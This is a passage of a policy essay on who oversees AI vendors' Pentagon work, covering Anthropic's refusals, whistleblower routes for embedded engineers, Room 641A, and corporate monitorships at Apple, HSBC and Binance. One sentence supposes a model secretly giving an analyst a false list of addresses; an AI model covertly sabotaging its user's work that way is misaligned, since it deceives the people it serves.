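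A democratic complaint underlies the practical one. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public has no similar power over Amodei or Altman. A board can also abandon the company's limits on use as freely as it adopted them. Even Anthropic, which held out longest, had relaxed its policy for the Pentagon enough to permit offensive cyber operations.

Altman accepts much of this argument. At a staff meeting in early March, he told employees that they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. He was defending a contract he had just signed, but he was right that OpenAI couldn't be a dependable supplier if its staff voted on each war. Strictly speaking, though, he was talking about military decisions, not breaches of the contract. An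 engineer who believes a search breaks OpenAI's terms has a different complaint from one who dislikes a bombing campaign, though she might not trust her managers to see the difference.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to corporate control for almost the opposite reason. She told The Intercept that she worried about private corporations making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", among which she counted the guardrails that limit a military's use of AI. She also criticised the Pentagon's apparent wish for a model with few refusals, so she is not calling for weaker safeguards. Her argument suggests that the state should set the limits and answer for them, which would make embedded vendor staff the wrong people for the job even when they do it well.

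### The case for a right to refuse

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and it seems reasonable that suppliers can choose their customers too. Amodei accepted in his 26 February statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

Even Joel Thayer, who defends the designation and filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, grants part of this. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," he wrote in a statement published by the America First Policy Institute (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But he objected to a vendor of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could answer that it had told the customer beforehand exactly what it would not supply.

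Some of Anthropic's reasons were also technical rather than political. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to direct lethal weapons without human control, and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The maker of a product often knows its faults better than the buyer does. Few people would call it a veto over the air force if an aircraft manufacturer refused to certify a plane for a certain manoeuvre.

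Elected officials and courts often can't see the secret work they are supposed to control, though the democratic objection also assumes that they can. An agency's lawyers may approve a programme in a memorandum that no judge reads, and when a case reaches court, judges defer heavily to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did here. Congress had received almost nothing about the AI contracts by July. The law may lag too. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the purchased phone records in the invented case are a fair example.

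Weak public checks on an agency do not by themselves make a company a good substitute. The company's staff would be judging the agency in the same secrecy, and the public would know no more about their decisions than about the agency's. But weak checks are a reason to let the company refuse some uses that the agency's lawyers approve.

### Refusing a service and vetoing an operation

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a company's power to refuse its own service with a power to veto government operations. When a company refuses service, the government is still free to do the job with other tools, whereas a veto would let the company decide whether the operation happens at all. Anthropic described its limits as a refusal of service, and Hegseth described them as a veto.

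How a company refuses affects which of these it is doing. The government can easily plan around a general rule it knows before it signs, while a right to approve each exception is closer to a share in command. It also matters whether the company refuses openly. According to Lawfare, part of the government's case was a fear of undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. No evidence emerged that Anthropic had built any, but refusing openly is different from interfering secretly. If a model tells the analyst that it won't run her search, she can object or look elsewhere. If it secretly gave her a false list of addresses, the company would be sabotaging her work, and she might send officers to the wrong door.

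The hardest case is a supplier that nobody can replace in time. When Claude was the only such model on classified networks, suddenly withdrawing it during a war could have halted operations, whatever the company intended. Michael's concern was fair to that extent, although Anthropic had no means of suddenly withdrawing Claude and had offered an orderly handover.

Having several suppliers largely removes that concern, because no single company can now hold up an operation by declining to take part. That makes refusal easier to defend, but also much less useful as a form of oversight. If OpenAI openly blocks the search for the protesters and the analyst runs it on Grok ten minutes later, OpenAI's product isn't involved, but the agency still has the addresses. Only someone with authority over the agency could stop the search, and that person would first have to hear about it.

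## Can staff report misuse outside the company, and what protects them?

The engineer can lawfully take some complaints to officials outside her company. Most large government bodies have an inspector general, who investigates crime, waste and abuse inside the organisation and reports to its head and to Congress. The Pentagon has one, and so does the intelligence community, the group of 18 agencies and other units that do America's intelligence work. The House and the Senate also each have an intelligence committee.

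Where she can report and how well the law protects her both depend on whether the search for phones near the demonstration counts as intelligence work, which she may not know. A headquarters could describe the same search as gathering intelligence or as protecting a base, and she has better legal protection if it is described as protecting a base.

### Where she can take a complaint

For ordinary Pentagon contracts, section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to certain people. These include inspectors general, members of Congress, law enforcement officials, the Pentagon staff who manage the contract, and anyone at the company whose job is to investigate misconduct. The employee must reasonably believe that she has evidence of gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, a violation of law related to the contract, or "a substantial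 and specific danger to public health or safety".

Section 4701 has no procedure for handling secrets, so she could report to someone on the list and still break the secrecy rules. An inspector general's office is probably the safest place to start because it has cleared investigators and secure rooms. The inspector general decides whether to look into the search, and section 4701 sets no deadline for that. The U.S. Code also puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an inquiry needs access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans. That is a serious weakness if the secretary's own office ordered the search.

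Intelligence employees and contractors have a separate process for reporting an "urgent concern" to Congress, which created it in 1998. The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, but "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" do not. Staff of contractors to the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies can report to the Pentagon's inspector general, and staff of any intelligence contractor can report to the intelligence community's inspector general.

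The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Under a December 2024 change to the law, the 14 days begin when the employee confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still uses the old rule, which counted from receipt of the complaint. An engineer who relied on that summary could wait for a decision without knowing that the 14 days would not start until she confirmed her intent.

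If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she can contact the committees herself. She must first send the agency head a statement of the complaint through the inspector general, and follow the head's directions for contacting the committees securely. Either way, the agency's leaders learn of the complaint before the committees learn what it says. The inspector general must generally keep her name confidential, but if she works in a small section, the leaders could probably guess who she is.

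| Route | What she may report | Who decides whether it goes further | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's inspector general, on an ordinary contract | Violations of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public | The inspector general, under the defense secretary's control on intelligence and sensitive plans | No deadline in section 4701 |
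| Inspector general, as an urgent concern | A serious problem, abuse or violation in an intelligence activity | The inspector general judges credibility, and the agency head must then forward it | 14 days, then 7 |
| Intelligence committees directly | The same urgent concern | She does, if the inspector general rejects or distorts it. The committees then choose what to do | None set for the committees |

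Under the December 2024 changes, the engineer can also report compartmented information she had no authority to see. The law treats the disclosure as authorised if she makes it to an intelligence agency's inspector general through the proper channels, but she still may not copy the file and take it home.

### Pressure on the inspectors general

In August 2019, a member of the intelligence community used the urgent-concern process to file a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, in a phone call, to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide.

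The acting intelligence director did not forward the complaint to the committees within seven days. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) supported him, concluding that a president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. But Atkinson had told the committees that a complaint existed, and the director handed it over on 25 September, about six weeks after it was filed instead of three. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

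In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so a director should no longer be able to block a complaint by deciding that it isn't one. DeVine explains that the director can still stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must give the congressional intelligence committees his reasons within seven days.

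A president can also remove the inspector general. The law requires the president to send the intelligence committees the reasons 30 days beforehand (hearing record, U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Trump gave notice of Atkinson's removal in April 2020 and immediately put him on leave. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without the required notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general may still pursue a complaint against the Pentagon's leaders, but the engineer has less reason to count on it after these dismissals.

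### If the search is lawful but breaks the contract

Suppose the search is lawful, as the agency's lawyers say, but violates OpenAI's contractual ban on deliberately tracking Americans. Section 4701 doesn't list breach of contract. The nearest category is abuse of authority, defined as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of a contract. The engineer could argue that officials who knowingly ignore the ban are undermining the contract. The officials would reply that a search their lawyers approved for a military purpose is not arbitrary. If OpenAI had announced the ban but left it out of the contract, she would have little basis for her argument.

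The intelligence rules are slightly more generous in protecting reports of "mismanagement" even when it isn't gross. But DeVine notes that they don't cover disagreements over policy or strategy unless the employee has a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality.

She would do better to report the search as a suspected violation of law. Searching Americans' location records without a warrant raises a real constitutional question, and she needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, so she may be protected even if the lawyers turn out to be right. This won't work for every red line. Senator Warren has pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war, so an engineer who saw the model directing one might have no violation to report. She could try to show a specific danger to public safety, but an inspector general might reasonably tell her that OpenAI's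 lawyers should take up the breach with the Pentagon.

### Protection against reprisals

If OpenAI dismisses her for reporting the search and section 4701 applies, she has a fairly strong remedy, which OpenAI can't make her sign away. She has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief, which can include reinstatement and back pay. If the agency denies relief, or hasn't decided after 210 days, she can sue OpenAI in federal court and ask for a jury.

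Under Section 4701, though, she could sue the company but not the section head, who may be the person who wants her gone. The law prohibits a company from punishing an employee at an official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If the section head has the power to decide who works in his section and orders OpenAI to withdraw her, the company could say it had no choice. The Pentagon could discipline him.

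Section 4701 doesn't apply to the intelligence community, or to what a contractor's employee learns while working for one of its members. A different section, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, prohibits reprisals against contractor staff at the CIA, the NSA, four other named agencies and any unit the President designates. It covers reprisals by officials as well as by the company, and these include significant changes to someone's duties. But it leaves enforcement to the President and gives the employee no right to sue. It may protect her well against a vindictive manager, but it protects her much less if she has reported something the White House wanted done.

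The intelligence branches of the Army and the other services belong to the intelligence community but are not among the six named agencies. An engineer working for one of them therefore appears to lose section 4701's protection without gaining the other section's, unless the President has designated that branch. An OpenAI engineer at a combatant command may be better protected, since OpenAI says its agreement excludes the intelligence agencies. If OpenAI later agreed to serve the NSA, its engineers there would have the other section's weaker protection.

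A separate law prohibits officials from revoking a clearance as a reprisal, and Congress extended it to intelligence contractors in 2018. DeVine reported in 2022 that the law allowed neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel led by the intelligence community's inspector general, but the agency doesn't have to accept the panel's recommendation. None of these laws protects an engineer who gives secrets to a journalist.

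### New laws for AI workers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect AI companies' staff who report violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect reports to Congress, regulators, law enforcement or their own managers. Staff could sue if the Labor Department hadn't decided their retaliation complaint within 180 days, and those who won would get double back pay.

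The bill has no exception for intelligence work, so it could give the right to sue to some engineers who now lack it. However, it protects only lawful disclosures and restrains only the employer. It would not stop a Pentagon section head from ending an engineer's access, because the Pentagon does not employ the engineer. Reporting a breach of a red line would be protected only if the breach also broke federal law or created a danger of the kind described.

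The U.S. Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026 two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the Act in mid-October, and neither version is known to have become law by early December.

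State laws offer little help with secret work. Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects workers who report a danger only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The search for protesters' phones falls far below that threshold. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law protects.

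New York is unusual in protecting workers who report more than illegal conduct. In September, its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential state portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An engineer could use the portal to report what happens at her company's offices, but it isn't an appropriate channel for federal secrets.

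### Mark Klein and Room 641A

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, had no clearance when he exposed a government surveillance system inside an AT&T building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. AT&T had transferred him there in 2003, and he maintained the equipment connecting its network to the rest of the internet. Only workers with NSA clearances could enter Room 641A, on the sixth floor. Cohn's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* describes a "splitter cabinet" beside the room that copied the traffic passing through AT&T's cables, sending one copy on to its destination and the other into the room.

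Klein came across the arrangement through his ordinary work. Pernot's *The NSA and the Telecoms* reports that a circuit Klein maintained had problems and he suspected the cause was in the secret room, so he asked for help from the only colleague cleared to enter it. Before he retired in May 2004, he collected several hundred pages of documents about the room, according to Frontline's *Mark Klein*.

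In January 2006 Klein rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. EFF's lawyers had heard rumours of mass surveillance from people in the industry, but none of them would go on the record or supply documents. EFF used Klein's sworn statement and AT&T's diagrams in *Hepting v. AT&T*, its lawsuit against the company. When a Justice Department lawyer heard about the papers, he told Cohn, then EFF's legal director, that they could be classified even without markings and that only the government could tell. Klein also spoke to news organisations, congressional staff and at least two senators, according to an EFF obituary quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Klein, AT&T Whistleblower Who Revealed NSA Mass Spying, Has Died* (2025).

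Klein was an excellent witness to how the system was built. He could show that the splitter copied everything on those cables, including Americans' messages, and outside experts confirmed that the design made sense as a way to tap the internet. He couldn't see which messages the NSA kept, whom it was looking for, or what legal authority it claimed. Similarly, the engineer may never learn why an analyst ran a particular search, but if she connected the model to a broker's database of American phones, or saw somebody switch off a classifier, she could testify to that in detail. Permanent features like these are also easier to prove than one person's intentions.

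Klein had no clearance, which limited what he saw but left him much freer to speak. An embedded engineer cleared to enter the equivalent of Room 641A would know more than he did and could lawfully tell far fewer people. She might give an inspector general better evidence than Klein gave EFF, but she couldn't take it to such a group herself, and the public might never hear of it.

The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether AT&T had broken the law. Klein went to Washington to argue against immunity for the telephone companies while Congress was considering it, according to E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying*. Congress granted the immunity in July 2008. Under the new law, courts had to dismiss these cases if the Attorney General certified that the surveillance had not happened, was legal, or had the President's authorisation, according to EFF. The Attorney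 General filed the certification that September, and Judge Vaughn Walker dismissed the claims on 3 June 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the case ended at the Supreme Court in October 2012.

Klein's disclosure gave the public and the courts solid evidence in place of rumour, and EFF credits him with helping to bring about many reforms. EFF also says that Congress and the courts never took the steps needed to end the mass surveillance. AT&T threatened to sue him but decided not to. The company had taken part in the programme, so complaining to its managers would probably have achieved little. An AI company that helps with a secret programme might hope for the immunity that Congress gave AT&T, and so have less reason to listen to an engineer who objects.

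## How much access do corporate monitors get?

Corporate monitors have several advantages over the embedded engineer. They usually arrive after an organisation has broken the law, their whole job is to check on it, and they are backed by a judge or prosecutor who can punish the organisation. Even so, Apple fought its monitor over interviews, lawyers and fees, and HSBC's monitor wrote a long report that the public has never seen.

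### How a monitorship works

A judge can order a monitorship after a trial, as happened to Apple, but more often a company accepts one in a settlement with prosecutors. In the settlement, the company may plead guilty, sign a deferred prosecution agreement (prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises), or sign a non-prosecution agreement (prosecutors file no charges).

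*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a memorandum by the acting deputy attorney general, sets out the US Justice Department's basic rules for such agreements. The monitor is an independent third party who works for neither the company nor the government. A committee of prosecutors considers the candidates, so that no single official can give the job to a friend, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve the choice. The company also had to promise not to hire the monitor for at least a year afterwards. The department's Criminal Division now requires two years, under *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite, and prosecutors can ask for others.

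Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes what monitors could do under recent settlements with the commodities trader Glencore, the defence contractor Raytheon and TD Bank. (Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, represented Apple in the case below.) The monitor drafts a work plan, and the company may comment on it. The company must then give the monitor comprehensive access to its premises, internal systems, employees and records. Monitors typically run their own tests instead of relying on the company's, and they send each report to the company and the Justice Department at the same time. These monitorships last three years, and the company pays for them.

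A monitor recommends changes but can't order them. Under the 2008 memorandum, the company decides whether to accept a recommendation. If it refuses, the monitor, the company or both should tell prosecutors, who may consider the refusal when they judge whether the company has kept the agreement. The settlements that Gibson Dunn examined are stricter, requiring the company to adopt every recommendation by a deadline unless it persuades the Justice Department otherwise.

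A monitor's access is backed by the threat that prosecutors will extend the monitorship or go ahead with the charges. Boeing's case suggests that the threat is real but that companies can negotiate. The Justice Department accused Boeing of breaching a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, which had no monitor, and then agreed in 2025 to withdraw the charge in exchange for a new agreement.

Monitors can also bypass a company's leaders. Morford wanted each agreement to list the kinds of new misconduct that a monitor must report to the government. He also said monitors should sometimes report to the government without telling the company, for example when senior managers are involved or the misconduct endangers the public. By contrast, the urgent-concern process for intelligence work alerts the agency's head.

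### Apple and the e-books monitor

In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had helped five of the six largest American publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. She ordered Apple to adopt antitrust policies and training, and provided for a monitor to "review and evaluate" them. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple proposed candidates. Apple could object to them, but it couldn't suggest its own without the plaintiffs' agreement. On 16 October Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had worked as a monitor before.

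Relations between Apple and its monitor, Bromwich, broke down within weeks, according to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York (*United States v. Apple Inc*, 2015). Cote had ordered the monitor to assess Apple's policies "as they exist 90 days after his or her appointment". Apple took this to mean that he had nothing to review until mid-January. Bromwich had gathered from private conversations with Cote that she wanted a fast start, and within six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board. By the sixteenth day he had accused the company of withholding documents and stalling over interviews.

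He then tried to bypass Apple's outside lawyers, who he thought were acting as a shield. He wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, proposing direct contact with senior managers. Three weeks later he complained to Cook and the board about the company's "confrontational and obstructionist approach". He told one director that a monitor had to "crawl into a company". The appeals judges attributed his expectations to his earlier monitorships, which had all come from settlements. He said none of those organisations had hired outside lawyers to deal with him.

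Bromwich's pay made the conflict worse. Apple had to pay him, but its opponents in the lawsuit approved the terms. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 per cent administrative fee, plus $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer, because he lacked antitrust expertise. His bill for the first two weeks was $138,432.40. Apple could suspect him of adding interviews to earn more, and any complaint it made about him also threatened his income. The Second Circuit called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". After mediation, his rate fell to $1,000 an hour.

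In January 2014 Cote refused to remove Bromwich or suspend the monitorship. She had already dropped a plan for monthly private briefings with him, and she confirmed that Apple's employees could have a lawyer present at interviews. A month later, the Second Circuit also declined to suspend the monitorship, but it held the Justice Department and the states to the narrow reading of his job that they had accepted in court. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's antitrust programmes were suitable and how Apple taught them to its staff, but he couldn't investigate whether staff were obeying the law. His document requests and interviews had to be relevant to those programmes.

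In May 2015, the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, though with evident discomfort. Bromwich had given Apple's opponents a sworn statement to file with their own brief, which the court called "the opposite of best practice". Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put more of the blame on Apple. Cote had given the company a simple procedure: raise an objection with the other side within ten days, then bring it to her if they couldn't settle it. Apple had mostly held back its objections, and Cote dealt promptly with those it did raise.

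Bromwich delivered his fourth report in October 2015, two years after his appointment (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*). The monitorship ended soon afterwards.

The Second Circuit's distinction between checking a programme and checking conduct would matter a great deal at the Pentagon. A monitor with Bromwich's mandate could find out whether a headquarters had a policy against tracking Americans and had trained its analysts to follow it, but she could not open the log to see whether an analyst had tracked the protesters. She could do her job properly and report that the policy was excellent while analysts continued the searches.

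More encouragingly, Furman argues that Apple's monitorship survived because a judge could settle disputes, even though Apple was hostile, rich and well represented and the monitor made mistakes. There is no one in the published parts of the contract who could do the same when an OpenAI engineer and a section head disagree about what she may see.

### HSBC and the sealed report

HSBC, the London-based bank, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012 over sanctions breaches and failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Its monitor was Michael Cherkasky, head of the compliance firm Exiger, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*.

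Some of the HSBC monitor's findings are public. Prosecutors reported in a summary filed with the court in April 2015 that he thought the bank was progressing too slowly, and that senior managers in one of its American businesses had pushed back against critical internal audits. HSBC has also disclosed serious problems that he identified, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*. But his full 1,000-page report stayed under seal.

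Hubert Dean Moore, a mortgage customer from Pennsylvania who had complained about HSBC to a consumer regulator, asked the court for the monitor's report to find out whether the bank still had problems. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with some redactions. He reasoned that the report was a "judicial document", to which the public has a qualified right of access, because it was relevant to his supervision of the agreement and to how the case would end, as Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Denies Public Access to Monitors Reports on Separation of Powers* explains.

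HSBC and the Justice Department, which was overseeing the bank, both appealed. They had argued that publication would make employees less willing to talk to the monitor and would show criminals where the bank's controls were weak. Both concerns have some merit, particularly the one about criminals.

The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017 on other grounds. It held that the report was not a judicial document because it was not relevant to anything the court had to decide. Gleeson had encroached on the executive branch's job of enforcing the law by overseeing how prosecutors carried out the agreement, according to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed but called on Congress to give judges explicit power to supervise such agreements.

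In the Apple case, a judge ordered the monitorship and could settle disputes about it. HSBC's monitorship came from a deal with prosecutors, so after this ruling the judge had very little to do. Of those who read the report, only the Justice Department could prosecute the bank for breaking the agreement. Outsiders have to trust that prosecutors read the report carefully and acted on it.

### What monitors still can't see

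A company can withhold some documents even from a monitor with formally comprehensive access. Legal privilege protects confidential advice between a company and its lawyers. Because a monitor is not the company's lawyer, a company that shows its monitor a privileged memo may lose the right to keep it from others. Settlements therefore commonly let a company withhold such documents if it works with the monitor to find another way to supply the information. In the invented case, the privileged documents would include the memorandum in which the agency's lawyers found the search lawful, which an overseer would want to read before almost anything else.

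Foreign law creates a similar gap. An American settlement binds the company but doesn't change the law in other countries where it operates. Bank secrecy or data protection rules may forbid a local branch to show customers' records to an American monitor, and an employee who handed them over could be committing an offence. Outsiders can't easily judge how far such rules held Cherkasky back, because his report remained sealed. At the Pentagon, classified compartments could similarly keep records from an overseer.

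Employees can also withhold information. They know a monitor may pass what they say to prosecutors, so they have good reason to bring a lawyer and answer only the question asked. An embedded engineer might get more candid answers than a monitor, since analysts may tell a colleague things they would not tell an inspector.

The mandate can also be too narrow. Morford wanted a monitor's duties to be no broader than necessary to prevent the same misconduct from recurring, and ruled out investigating the past for its own sake. He also warned against making them so narrow that the monitor couldn't judge whether the reforms worked. Since May 2025, Criminal Division prosecutors have also had to approve a cost estimate before each phase of a monitor's review, and the company can't pay more than the estimate unless they agree in writing. A monitor who finds something unexpected may therefore need permission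 to spend time on it.

### Justice Department policy from 2008 to 2026

The Justice Department issued Morford's memorandum under pressure from members of Congress who wanted to regulate the use of monitors. It appeared on the eve of a hearing where John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, was to testify about his own appointment as a monitor, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008). The memorandum's selection rules dealt with the suspicion of favouritism, but some companies told GAO (2009) that they had little leverage over the amount and scope of their monitors' work. In 2010 the Justice Department added a principle that each agreement should explain what role the department would play in disputes between a company and its monitor.

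By 2023, prosecutors deciding whether to require a monitor were to weigh ten factors, with no presumption either way, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. The Trump administration took a much less favourable view of monitors. On 19 March 2025 prosecutors ended the monitorship of Glencore, which had pleaded guilty in a bribery and market manipulation case. The Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) took effect the same day. It cites the government's "sole discretion" and gives no reason beyond "the facts and circumstances".

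Glencore paid $142 million for its two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). Bloomberg Law also reported that officials had told other monitors to stop work while the Justice Department reviewed whether to keep them. Companies and monitors each got a meeting to argue their side. A source told Prentice and Lynch, in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (2025), that some companies had been pressing to have their monitors removed. The department kept at least one monitor, at TD Bank.

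Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, set out the new approach on 12 May 2025. Before imposing a monitor, prosecutors must consider:

- the risk of further crime that would significantly affect American interests;
- whether another regulator could do the job;
- the state of the company's compliance programme and culture;
- whether the company can test and update its own controls.

He also capped monitors' hourly rates and required the company, the monitor and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against "monitor overreach". Some of this seems a sensible response to the trouble at Apple, where nobody had settled the fees or the timetable in advance. But the memorandum describes a monitorship as "a collaborative endeavor", and collaboration works best when the company wants to reform.

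By Gibson Dunn's count, the Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025. In September, it ended the monitorship at NatWest Markets, part of a British bank. Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One* counts one new monitorship that year, perhaps because it includes the "independent compliance consultant" that Boeing agreed to hire. Most companies with continuing obligations now report on their own compliance.

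In October 2026 the Justice Department put its Corporate Enforcement Section in charge of overseeing companies' compliance with criminal settlements, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). Prosecutors can do some of a monitor's work themselves, but a small office in Washington is unlikely to spend three years inside one company.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance still has two monitors from its 2023 settlements, one for the Justice Department and one for the Treasury's financial crimes office, and its case illustrates how little outsiders learn. Early in 2026, news outlets reported that Binance had let large sums flow to Iran-linked entities and had fired internal investigators. Fortune (2026) noted that both monitors stayed silent. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the acting attorney general in April asking about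 the status of Binance's obligations. Representatives Casten and Meeks (2026) wrote to the government and to both monitors in May.

*Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reports that in September prosecutors were investigating whether Binance had knowingly allowed the transfers, with the monitorship due to run until May 2027. Binance denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have filed no charges. The monitors may have warned the government long before newspapers reported the transfers, or they may have missed them. Because the monitors have said nothing publicly, members of Congress had to write letters to try to find out.

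### Monitors and embedded AI staff compared

The table compares the monitors in recent settlements, Boeing's consultant, and OpenAI's embedded staff. The descriptions of the monitors and the consultant come from Gibson Dunn. OpenAI's contract is the best documented of the AI companies' contracts.

| | Monitor in a recent settlement | Boeing's consultant | OpenAI's embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
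| Source of authority | Settlement with prosecutors | Non-prosecution agreement | Contract with the Pentagon. The government has redacted its oversight section |
| Right to records | Comprehensive access to systems, staff and records | The agreement doesn't address it | None in the public text |
| Who receives the report | Company and Justice Department at the same time | Justice Department, after Boeing has given its input | No reporting duty in the public text. Secrecy rules limit whom staff may tell |
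| What follows a refusal | Company must comply unless the Justice Department sides with it | Boeing may decline but must give a reason | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach |

Boeing's consultant helps the company assess itself, watches the company's own tests and writes the work plan jointly with it. This is already weak oversight, and OpenAI's staff appear to have less access than that, based on the public evidence. The redacted section might bring their role closer to a monitor's, except in what happens after a refusal.

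A monitor has power over a company because a third party can punish the company for ignoring the monitor's requests. The monitor loses that power as soon as the third party loses interest, as the Justice Department did with Glencore. Under the published terms, OpenAI's staff have only their own employer to back their requests. Morford's definition of a "corporation" includes government entities, so the idea of monitoring one isn't new to the Justice Department. But federal prosecutors don't bring criminal charges against the Pentagon, so a monitor there would need some other authority to punish refusals.

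## Do monitors stay independent, and do they change behaviour?

Prosecutors can't make a monitor write a tough report, even if they give her access to every office and file in a company. She can be captured, becoming more lenient towards the company without anyone bribing her. Even a monitor who stays tough may achieve little if the company behaves well only while she is there.

### What draws overseers towards the people they watch

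Pay is the most obvious cause of capture. An overseer has a reason to please the organisation she checks if it pays her and can stop paying her. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) points out that companies pay their monitors but can't drop them as they could ordinary auditors, because a settlement fixes how long the monitor stays.

The embedded engineer has no such protection. OpenAI pays her salary, and the Pentagon, which pays OpenAI, can switch to another vendor. The contract may not matter much to so large a company, but Anthropic's experience suggests that angering the Pentagon can also endanger a company's civilian revenue. Even if the engineer never thinks about this, the managers who decide whether to pursue her complaint surely will.

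An overseer whose current pay is secure can still be influenced by the hope of future work. A monitor may want the company as a client later, which is why many settlements impose a cooling-off period. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez explains in Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) that not every agency requires one, and that the American Bar Association's standards for monitors aren't binding. Monitors may also hope that prosecutors will appoint them again, which would make them harsher. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) counted 42 monitors, 23 of whom had worked for the Justice Department. Most of the companies GAO interviewed didn't mind, but some questioned whether such monitors could be impartial.

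An engineer with a clearance is an attractive hire for the agency and its other contractors. None of the published contract terms bars her from working for them after she leaves OpenAI. To get such a job, she may need a reference from a section head whose search she questioned.

Daily familiarity has a similar effect without any calculation on her part. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. After six months of lunches with the analysts, the engineer will find it easier to assume there is a good reason for the search around the street corner.

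The engineer also relies on her hosts for information. Gallo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an outsider who is independent of managers can judge them more fairly but learns less about the firm. Without a monitor's right to see records, the engineer depends on her hosts' goodwill, and asking an awkward question may make them less willing to answer the next one.

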